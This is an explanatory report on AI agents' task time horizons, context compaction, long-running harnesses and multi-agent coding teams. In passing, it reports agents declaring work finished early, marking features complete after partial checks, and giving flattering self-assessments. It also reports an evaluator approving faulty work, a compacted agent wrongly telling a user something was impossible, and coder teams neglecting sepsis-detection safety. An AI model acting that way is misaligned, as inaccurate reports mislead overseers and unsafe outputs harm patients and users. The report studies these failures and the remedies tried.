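If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord reasoned that this pattern would arise if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He took the rough fit to METR's early data as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. However, the hazard would also be constant, though lower, if agents always repaired the same share of their errors.

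The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which is close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data.

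The 2026 figures fit the half-life model less well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. The table compares the half-life predictions with METR's estimates for individual models, which Metavert also gives.

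| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 1 h 35 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h | 1 h 54 min | 1 h 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h | 2 h 4 min | 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h | 1 h 50 min | 54 min |
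| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 5 h 36 min | 3 h 6 min |

No single row is conclusive. METR's range for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 61 hours, and a 5-hour half-life would imply an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, close to the reported value. But METR's estimate of the 80% horizon is below the prediction for all six models, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. These are not six independent tests, because the models attempted the same tasks, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

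The fitted curve may account for part of the gap, since failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which moves the two horizons further apart. Differences between tasks of the same length can also widen the gap. METR found that on about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent's runs either all succeeded or all failed. If each run had an even chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The time a task takes humans clearly leaves out a great deal about how hard it is for a particular agent.

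A mixture of easy and hard tasks pulls the two horizons apart even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate is then

$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t/40} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t}$$

with $t$ in hours. It reaches 80% at about 42 minutes and 50% at just under four hours, a ratio of 0.18, which is typical of the models in the table. At the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds on 93% of its attempts at the easy tasks and 7% of its attempts at the hard ones. Very few tasks are anything like a coin toss.

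This is more useful than the average for deciding what to delegate. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails on about half of 12-hour tasks, but not at random. It can do some tasks of that length almost every time, while retrying others rarely helps. Running the agent several times on a sample of one's own tasks would help tell them apart.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull curve:

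$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale of the curve and $k$ its shape. The hazard is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% implies 1.8 hours at 80%, close to METR's figure. The implied 99% horizon is under a minute, compared with about ten minutes for the half-life model. Ord stresses how uncertain such extrapolations are, since the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

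The falling hazard could come from differences in difficulty between tasks. In the mixture above, the hazard is constant within every task, but the average curve falls in the same way because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. The data therefore do not show that agents make fewer errors later in a task.

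Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves this more generally. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models in the table, the curve could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks in which the hazard rises.

Repeated runs of the same task help somewhat, because they show how much tasks differ. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally demanding two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. Zhao made this kind of comparison with METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In the main analysis of the newer data, the hazard appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the result was no longer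 clear for any of the ten.

### Whether a long task is harder than its parts

Zhao's comparison assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as the same work in a short task. Zhao tested this on a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. Qwen3-8B got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

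The longer version's prompt also contained longer lists of numbers, which accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave that model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the short-task level. These were small models without tools, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current coding agents. But the result suggests that tests could do more than catch errors, because an agent that has confirmed one stage of its work may be able to treat the next as a fresh, shorter task.

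Peng, Lyu and colleagues propose a way to measure such effects for full-sized tasks. Suppose an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. If the repairs are independent, it should complete all four in one run about 41% of the time, because $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. A success rate near 41% would need no further explanation. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the long task has added some difficulty of its own. They call the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates the horizon residual:

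$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In this example it is $\ln(0.41/0.10) \approx 1.41$. A value of zero means success on the short parts fully predicts success on the whole task. A negative value means the agent does better on the whole task than the parts predict, perhaps because it can go back and repair an earlier stage when a later test fails.

*Benchmarking the Residual* is a proposal and does not measure the residual for any agent, but it collects results that suggest the residual would often be positive. ChainSWE, a benchmark from July 2026, contains 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier bugs in the chain had been correctly repaired for them, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Ordinary compounding cannot explain this drop, because both figures count individual bugs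 rather than completed chains. Of the 663 later bugs that agents failed to fix while building on their own work, they could fix 318 when they started from correct code.

SWE-Milestone, another benchmark from 2026, divides the development of seven projects into 98 milestones. Agents scored about 80% or more when they began each milestone from the developers' own code. When a single agent had to carry its own code from milestone to milestone, the best score was 38%. It is unclear how much of that drop goes beyond the effect of compounding failures, because nobody has calculated the expected score by multiplying the separate scores along each chain of dependent milestones.

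An agent that starts from correct code also gets information it would otherwise have to work out, such as how the developers divided up the job. And if each short part has its own budget, the agent may get more time in total than it would for the whole task. Both advantages would make the parts look easier than they are within a long run. But it is hard to attribute all of ChainSWE's 22-point drop to them. Agents evidently leave behind code that makes their next job harder, and some of that code had presumably passed the tests they ran.

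### What happens after the first mistake

If test feedback helps agents recover from errors, agents with less of it should recover less often. Rahman and colleagues offer such a comparison, based on 2,518 runs. These include 565 from SWE-bench and related benchmarks and 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, in which agents do assorted jobs by typing commands into a Linux system. They call the Terminal-Bench jobs "computer use", though the agents did not use a graphical interface. Most of the runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

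Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. An agent could still recover by correcting the mistake or working around it.

The software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, although in about three quarters of cases they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning. The Terminal-Bench agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, Terminal-Bench agents continued for an average of 22 steps after the first mistake, compared with 10 for software agents.

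Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback available. A software agent can learn from a failing test that its code is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked, even if it never recognizes which earlier step caused the failure. Many terminal jobs have no test suite. The agent may learn from an error message that a command failed, but it has no comparable way to confirm that its next attempt fixed the problem. Within each group, noticing the mistake made almost no difference. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether they noticed or not, and Terminal-Bench agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they did not.

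If these recovery rates equal the share $c$ of errors repaired, the formula $1/(1-c)$ implies that correction lets software agents finish tasks about 3.6 times as long as they could without it, and Terminal-Bench agents only 1.2 times as long. This estimate is rough because a run that recovers may have survived several errors.

The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that tests caused the difference. The two groups had different tasks, and the Terminal-Bench tasks may have been harder or less forgiving. Some of the software agents' "mistakes" may also have been harmless, which would explain how the agents recovered without noticing anything. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast between the groups directional. A direct experiment would take the test suite away from some software agents, or give one to some Terminal-Bench agents, and change nothing else.

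They also tried adding another source of feedback by training a small model, Scout, on their labeled runs to judge whether each step was correct. Scout then chose the best of several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by the best agents. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. The gain was larger on Terminal-Bench, where agents had less feedback of their own, although most of Scout's training runs also came from that benchmark. Because Scout only selected among finished runs in these tests, it could not help on tasks where every attempt had failed.

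## Keeping track of the work over many hours

On a long task, a coding agent needs to keep track of which repairs it has already tried, why it chose one design over another, and what the user asked for hours earlier. A failing test doesn't record this history; it only gives evidence about the current code. In a short run, the full history stays in the prompt, but in a long one the harness has to remove some of it, and the agent must then rely on summaries and files.

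During a run, a coding agent processes far more text than any single prompt contains. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 steps per problem on SWE-rebench, a collection of repair tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a step, so most of the total is probably the same history sent repeatedly. Even so, a day-long project can produce enough new material to fill the context window several times.

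### Accuracy in a filling context window

Models start to use their context less well long before it is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

By 2026, models with the same advertised context limit differed widely in how well they retrieved information from long texts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares scores on MRCR v2, a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks for a particular one. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts between 512,000 and one million tokens.

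Models find a single passage more easily than they keep track of many items at once. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that on OOLONG-synth, a test of tracking many items, GPT-5.4's performance began to fall at about 40,000 tokens, or 4% of its context window. Repairing code from one very long prompt is harder still. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of such repairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model tested, solved only 22%.

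These tests give the model a long text all at once, whereas an agent builds up its prompt gradually and can look things up again. But an agent's history contains old versions of files it has since changed, which may confuse it in ways the tests do not measure.

Long prompts are also expensive. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much when the models were served with a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

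### What compaction removes

Compaction usually begins when the prompt nears the model's limit, though some harnesses compact at fixed intervals. A model usually writes the summary. Pi, an open-source harness, prompts it to include the goal, the user's constraints, progress so far, key decisions, next steps and critical details. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages word for word.

The summarizing model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. The next compaction works from the shortened history, so it cannot restore what was dropped and may discard more. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that work this way. If each compaction had a 90% chance of preserving some detail, such as a user's request to leave the invoice format alone, the detail would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten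 compactions.

An agent can also lose its own decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a simulated user complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse had stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running the small model Qwen3.8-27B, read Pi's code and worked out that an extension could intercept the copying and clean the text. It settled on this plan in its reasoning, but the harness compacted the history before the agent had written any of the extension. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that nothing could intercept the copying.

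Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session many times from a copy saved just before the compaction. The agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs with compaction switched off, in 13 of 35 with Pi's standard summary, and in 24 of 35 with a method Woolford and Suzuki developed. Their method keeps all messages between the user and the agent word for word, shortens the tool calls, drops their results, and lets the agent look up the full record.

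Pi does not pass the agent's reasoning to the model that writes the summary, so that model had no record of the decision. In 26 of the 35 standard runs, it wrote without qualification that an extension could not change the copying. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the copy function.

Several agents overcame a false summary, and the outcome depended more on whether the agent had the plan in mind before it reread Pi's copying code. Across all the compaction methods tested with Qwen, agents that had the plan in mind first carried it out in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that reread the code without it. They all read the same lines, but some treated the copy function as fixed while others considered it replaceable.

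The experiment shows how compaction can derail an agent, but not how often it does. Woolford and Suzuki chose the session because compaction had derailed it, and they also designed the method that did best. An agent that abandoned the plan might still have built something useful. The problem isn't confined to small models. When they ran the hosted model GPT-6.1 Terra from the same point, it kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with Pi's summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method that could not recover the earlier reasoning.

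Belcak and colleagues found that compaction did much less harm on ordinary benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compact their histories at various thresholds, some as low as 6,000 tokens, on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history.

Many of those tasks were too short to test compaction severely. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept everything on SWE-bench Verified, the longest prompt in each run had a median length of 18,000 tokens. Most of its runs would therefore never have compacted at the loosest setting, a threshold of 36,000 tokens. A harsher test started a new prompt after every action and carried over only the task and a short written state. The table gives the results.

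| Model and benchmark | Full history | New prompt after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

This is strong evidence that a capable model doesn't need to see its whole history to fix a bug, but weaker evidence about long projects. An agent fixing a bug can recover much of its progress from the repository. The agent in the Pi session had made a decision but written no code, so it couldn't recover that decision from the code.

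Older models seem to cope worse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks such as updating account balances. As the number of operations grew, success fell faster when the prompt contained only a carried-over state and recent messages than when it contained the full history. Shortening the prompt therefore helps only if the agent keeps the right information.

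### Records outside the context window

A harness can avoid permanently losing some information by saving everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that logs every event of a run outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve any part of the log later. Anthropic says it does this because it is difficult to know in advance which tokens an agent will need.

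A complete log helps only if the agent consults it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that when a summary is mostly right, the model acts as if it has all the information and does not reread the files. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that the model also cannot detect the summary's errors from the shortened prompt alone. With Woolford and Suzuki's method, agents searched the full record 37 times, but only eight of those searches concerned the design or earlier decisions. Six of the eight returned the lost plan, and five of the six agents that received it carried it out.

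Agents can also write down what matters as they go. Suppose the billing program's owner wants customers to be able to pay in several currencies, which might take a full day to build. The agent could keep a file of progress notes and record, for example, that the program now stores amounts in cents because refunds had rounding errors. The code may not show that reason, so the note preserves it, but the agent loses whatever it did not think to write down. Notes also go out of date. If a later edit breaks refunds again, the agent may rely on an old note that refunds work and not test them.

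Longer notes aren't necessarily better. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) gave agents material from earlier, related coding tasks and found that this material helped only when it was compact and correctly selected. Agents that searched it freely often gained little, and irrelevant material could make them do worse.

A task list records what remains to be done. For the currency project, it might have forty items, each with a check that must pass. The list covers the scope of the work but often leaves out how items are connected, so an agent working on refunds may not know that they must follow the rounding rule chosen for invoices. An agent will probably never build a feature that is missing from the list, and it will skip one that it has wrongly marked as finished.

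Version control, usually with the program Git, saves the exact state of the files each time the agent commits its work. The agent can compare versions or return to one that worked. Notes and commit messages can describe the code incorrectly, but the saved files are the code itself. The history usually omits attempts that the agent abandoned before committing, so a later session may waste time repeating them.

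Once these records exist, a harness can discard the whole prompt and start a new session that reads the files, which Anthropic calls a context reset. The new session doesn't start from a summary of a summary, or from the wrong answers that Sinha and colleagues found could lead a model into further errors. But the model has to use tokens to work out where the task stands, and it has only the information in the files.

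*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a simple method known as the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished task, starts an agent on it, runs the tests, adds the outcome to a progress file and repeats. The agent remembers nothing between tasks, so the record of the work is kept in files.

### Anthropic's initializer and coding agent

Anthropic published a fuller version in November 2025, which ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarizes. When Anthropic's engineers asked Claude to build a whole web application, it tended to attempt everything at once. It would run out of context halfway through a feature, and in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, Claude would begin a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job finished.

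To prevent both failures, the harness begins with a session called the initializer. It expands the user's request into a list of features, writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file and makes the first Git commit. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, each with testing steps and an initial status of "not passing". An agent about to stop early would therefore find a long list of unfinished work.

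Every later session uses the same model and tools with a different prompt, which makes it the coding agent. It follows a fixed routine:

1. Check which folder it is working in, then read the progress file and the Git history.
2. Choose the most important unfinished feature.
3. Start the application and test that its basic functions still work.
4. Build and test that one feature.
5. Commit the code and update the records.

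The test in step 3 lets the agent find damage from the previous session before adding new work. For the website copy, the agent would open a chat, send a message and check that a reply arrived.

The engineers stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. They also told the agent in the prompt that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. Neither measure makes a bad edit impossible, a point made about JSON in a talk page from AI Engineer (2026).

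The coding agent still sometimes marked features as complete after checking only part of the code. Anthropic gave it a tool for operating a web browser so it could click through the application as a user would. This exposed bugs it had missed when reading the code. However, the tool could not detect the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used them remained buggier.

Anthropic described the improvement as dramatic, but it was reporting on its own product, and ZenML notes that it gave no completion rates, bug counts or comparison with a simpler harness. The design is a sensible response to the failures Anthropic observed, though the account doesn't show how much each part helped.

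### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

By April 2026 Anthropic had a design with three agents. An Anthropic engineer says it was meant to address another failure, in which agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The specification describes the product and its general design but leaves out technical details, because a wrong detail could cause errors throughout the project. The generator then builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree on a "sprint contract". The agents communicate through files.

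After the sprint, the evaluator operates the running application in a browser and checks its data. It grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults. One sprint contract for a game-making program had 27 criteria for its level editor alone.

The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, conclude that it didn't matter, and approve the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

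Using Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer compared the three agents with a single agent on one request, a program for making retro video games. The single agent's editors looked plausible, but the characters in the finished game did not respond to the controls because of a fault in the connection between them and the part of the program that ran the game. The three agents produced a playable game with many more features, at more than 20 times the cost.

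The comparison is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the system's designer judged it. It also doesn't show that dividing the roles caused the improvement, because a single agent with 20 times its original budget and instructions to keep testing might have repaired the controls too.

Newer models made parts of these designs unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared its estimated context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so the earlier harness used context resets. Opus 4.5 mostly did not behave this way, so the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator had finished building it.

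This simpler version built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button did not record. But the engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model cannot do the task reliably on its own.

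### OpenAI's guidance for long Codex runs

OpenAI's guidance relies on similar files but uses only one agent. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes using GPT-5.3-Codex to build a design tool from an empty repository. The model ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

Codex worked from four text files. The first set the goals, the limits and the conditions for finishing. The second was a plan that divided the work into milestones, with commands for checking each one. The third told the agent how to work, and the fourth recorded its progress, its decisions and known faults. If a check failed, the agent had to fix the fault before starting the next milestone. The plan also recorded decisions so that the agent would not keep reversing them. Repeated reversals were roughly what went wrong in the Pi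 session.

Both companies store the definition of "finished" outside the context window and break the work into pieces that the agent can check. They differ most in who checks the work. Choi had the agent run commands such as tests and builds, while Anthropic's later design had another agent operate the product. Commands cost less to run and avoid the risk that a model will judge the work too generously, but they cannot detect a confusing screen or a missing feature that nobody wrote a test for.

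Choi credits the files with keeping the agent on course. That may be right, but this too is a company's account of its own product, and it describes a single run, which was not repeated without the files. Choi says the result was neither perfect nor ready for real users.

### Dividing the work among agents

Several agents can work at the same time, each with its own context window, so none of them needs to read the whole project. But each has little information about what the others have done, and hand-offs can fail, as they did when Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues had one agent search on behalf of another.

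Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried three ways of organizing agents for long projects such as an experimental web browser, according to Osmani's summary of the company's account. At first, all the agents had equal status and shared files, with locks to stop two agents from changing the same file at once. Agents waited for each other and made small, cautious changes instead of finishing difficult work. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents still coordinated badly.

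The third design gave agents different jobs. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for parts of the project. Workers each carried out one task without consulting other workers. Judges decided when a round of work was finished and whether to start again. Cursor reported that this solved most of the coordination problem, and that much of the system's behavior depended on the wording of the agents' prompts.

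An agent that concentrates on one task may never check whether the whole program works. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing a single agent with a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message each other. Every team used copies of a single Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

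In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of identifying at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favor. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating even 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the 100-patient test set, and nobody else, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

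Teams usually identified fewer cases than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own poorly predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

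Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the run records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, nine-agent teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they saw a problem elsewhere.

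Across the five models, single agents identified 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for how the agents tested their work, noticed problems and fixed them. That fits their explanation, but the model that labeled the runs had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

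Adding a group chat, several kinds of peer review, or review by the manager did not reliably close the gap across the models. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task for all five models. On the recommender task, teams came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points behind. Making one coder responsible increased testing and repair, while the document seems to have made the other coders' choices more cautious without making them test more.

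The study used only Claude models and deliberately conflicting goals, so it did not measure how often teams fail at ordinary programming. Its remedy is still easy to try on a coding project, because it only requires one agent to run the finished program and have permission to fix any problems it finds.

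## How long the tasks are that agents can finish

METR has the longest record of growth in the length of tasks AI can finish, with estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019. Its first estimates, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached two hours in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November.

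The length of tasks that agents can finish has grown faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the starting year and the tasks measured. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it calculated the doubling time with both the old and new tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 197 days |
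| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line through them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would change the trend even if the models' abilities had not. (The top row barely changes because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.)

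These differences greatly affect extrapolations. Over two years, horizons would grow 48-fold with a doubling time of 131 days, but almost 300-fold with a doubling time of 89 days.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a forecast from January was much too conservative. Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

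### Why the older tasks could not measure longer horizons

The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% range from about 5 hours to more than 60. Fitting a curve gives an accurate 50% horizon only if the set has plenty of tasks near that length, including some the agent solves and some it doesn't. METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the longest about 30 hours, and the newest models could already do most of the tasks in the set.

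Suppose a test contains ten 20-hour tasks, and the slope of the curve, $\beta$ in METR's formula, is 0.8. An agent that solves five of the ten has an estimated horizon of 20 hours. The estimate rises to 33 hours if it solves six, 58 if it solves seven, 113 if it solves eight, and 312 if it solves nine. A single faulty task could therefore add five working weeks to the estimate, the difference between solving eight and nine. If the agent solves all ten, the results set no upper limit on its horizon. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, but success on one-hour tasks is weak evidence about 50-hour ones.

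METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues used some in the November 20 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended.

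Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. This doubling time of about 110 days falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR found in January, so it is not a new acceleration.

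The work-week figure also fits the earlier estimates reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in early 2025, and reaching 40 hours from there takes a little over five doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 19 months, which gives a date of autumn 2026. The figure is round, though, and if it has METR's usual margin of a factor of two each way, the true horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimates, which adds to the uncertainty. Even so, GPT-6 Astra appears to be near the top of the range Cotra forecast for the end of the year.

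Models did worse on work that a program cannot score. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models could not check their answers by running something in either case, so the results fit the idea that agents depend heavily on feedback. But two kinds of task are a small sample, and agents may lack the judgment these tasks need for reasons unrelated to feedback. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told reporters that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

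In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the time horizons commentators extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's, at 80% success.

### What the Berkeley reanalysis changes

In October, Nguyen and Fithian went back to METR's older set of 228 tasks and asked whether a different statistical model would describe the results better. In place of METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they used a flexible curve, $f$, which can be flat in some places and steep in others:

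$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of agent $j$, and all agents share the same curve and slope, $\beta$. A fuller version borrows from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which is only partly predicted by the time a human takes to do the task.

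To test the new models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted each model to the rest, and compared its predictions with the held-out results. Both new models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because difficulty hardly rises over that range. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original margins of error.

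Nguyen and Fithian say their reanalysis does not challenge the growth trend. When they plotted each agent's ability score instead of its horizon, and rescaled the scores to fit on METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to track models' capability quite well, even where it converts that capability into minutes inaccurately. The reanalysis mostly corrects the horizons of older models.

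Nguyen and Fithian also found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The straight-line model would have predicted about 60%. Extra runs of the same task therefore add less information than the model implies, and METR would learn more from new tasks.

Their warning about longer tasks applies to the November results. There is no reason to assume that the roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could raise an agent's time horizon from 30 hours to 100. If it becomes steeper, progress would appear to stall even though models were improving as fast as before. In some fields, human time hardly predicts success at all, as METR found when it tried to calculate time horizons for understanding videos.

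### SWE-Marathon

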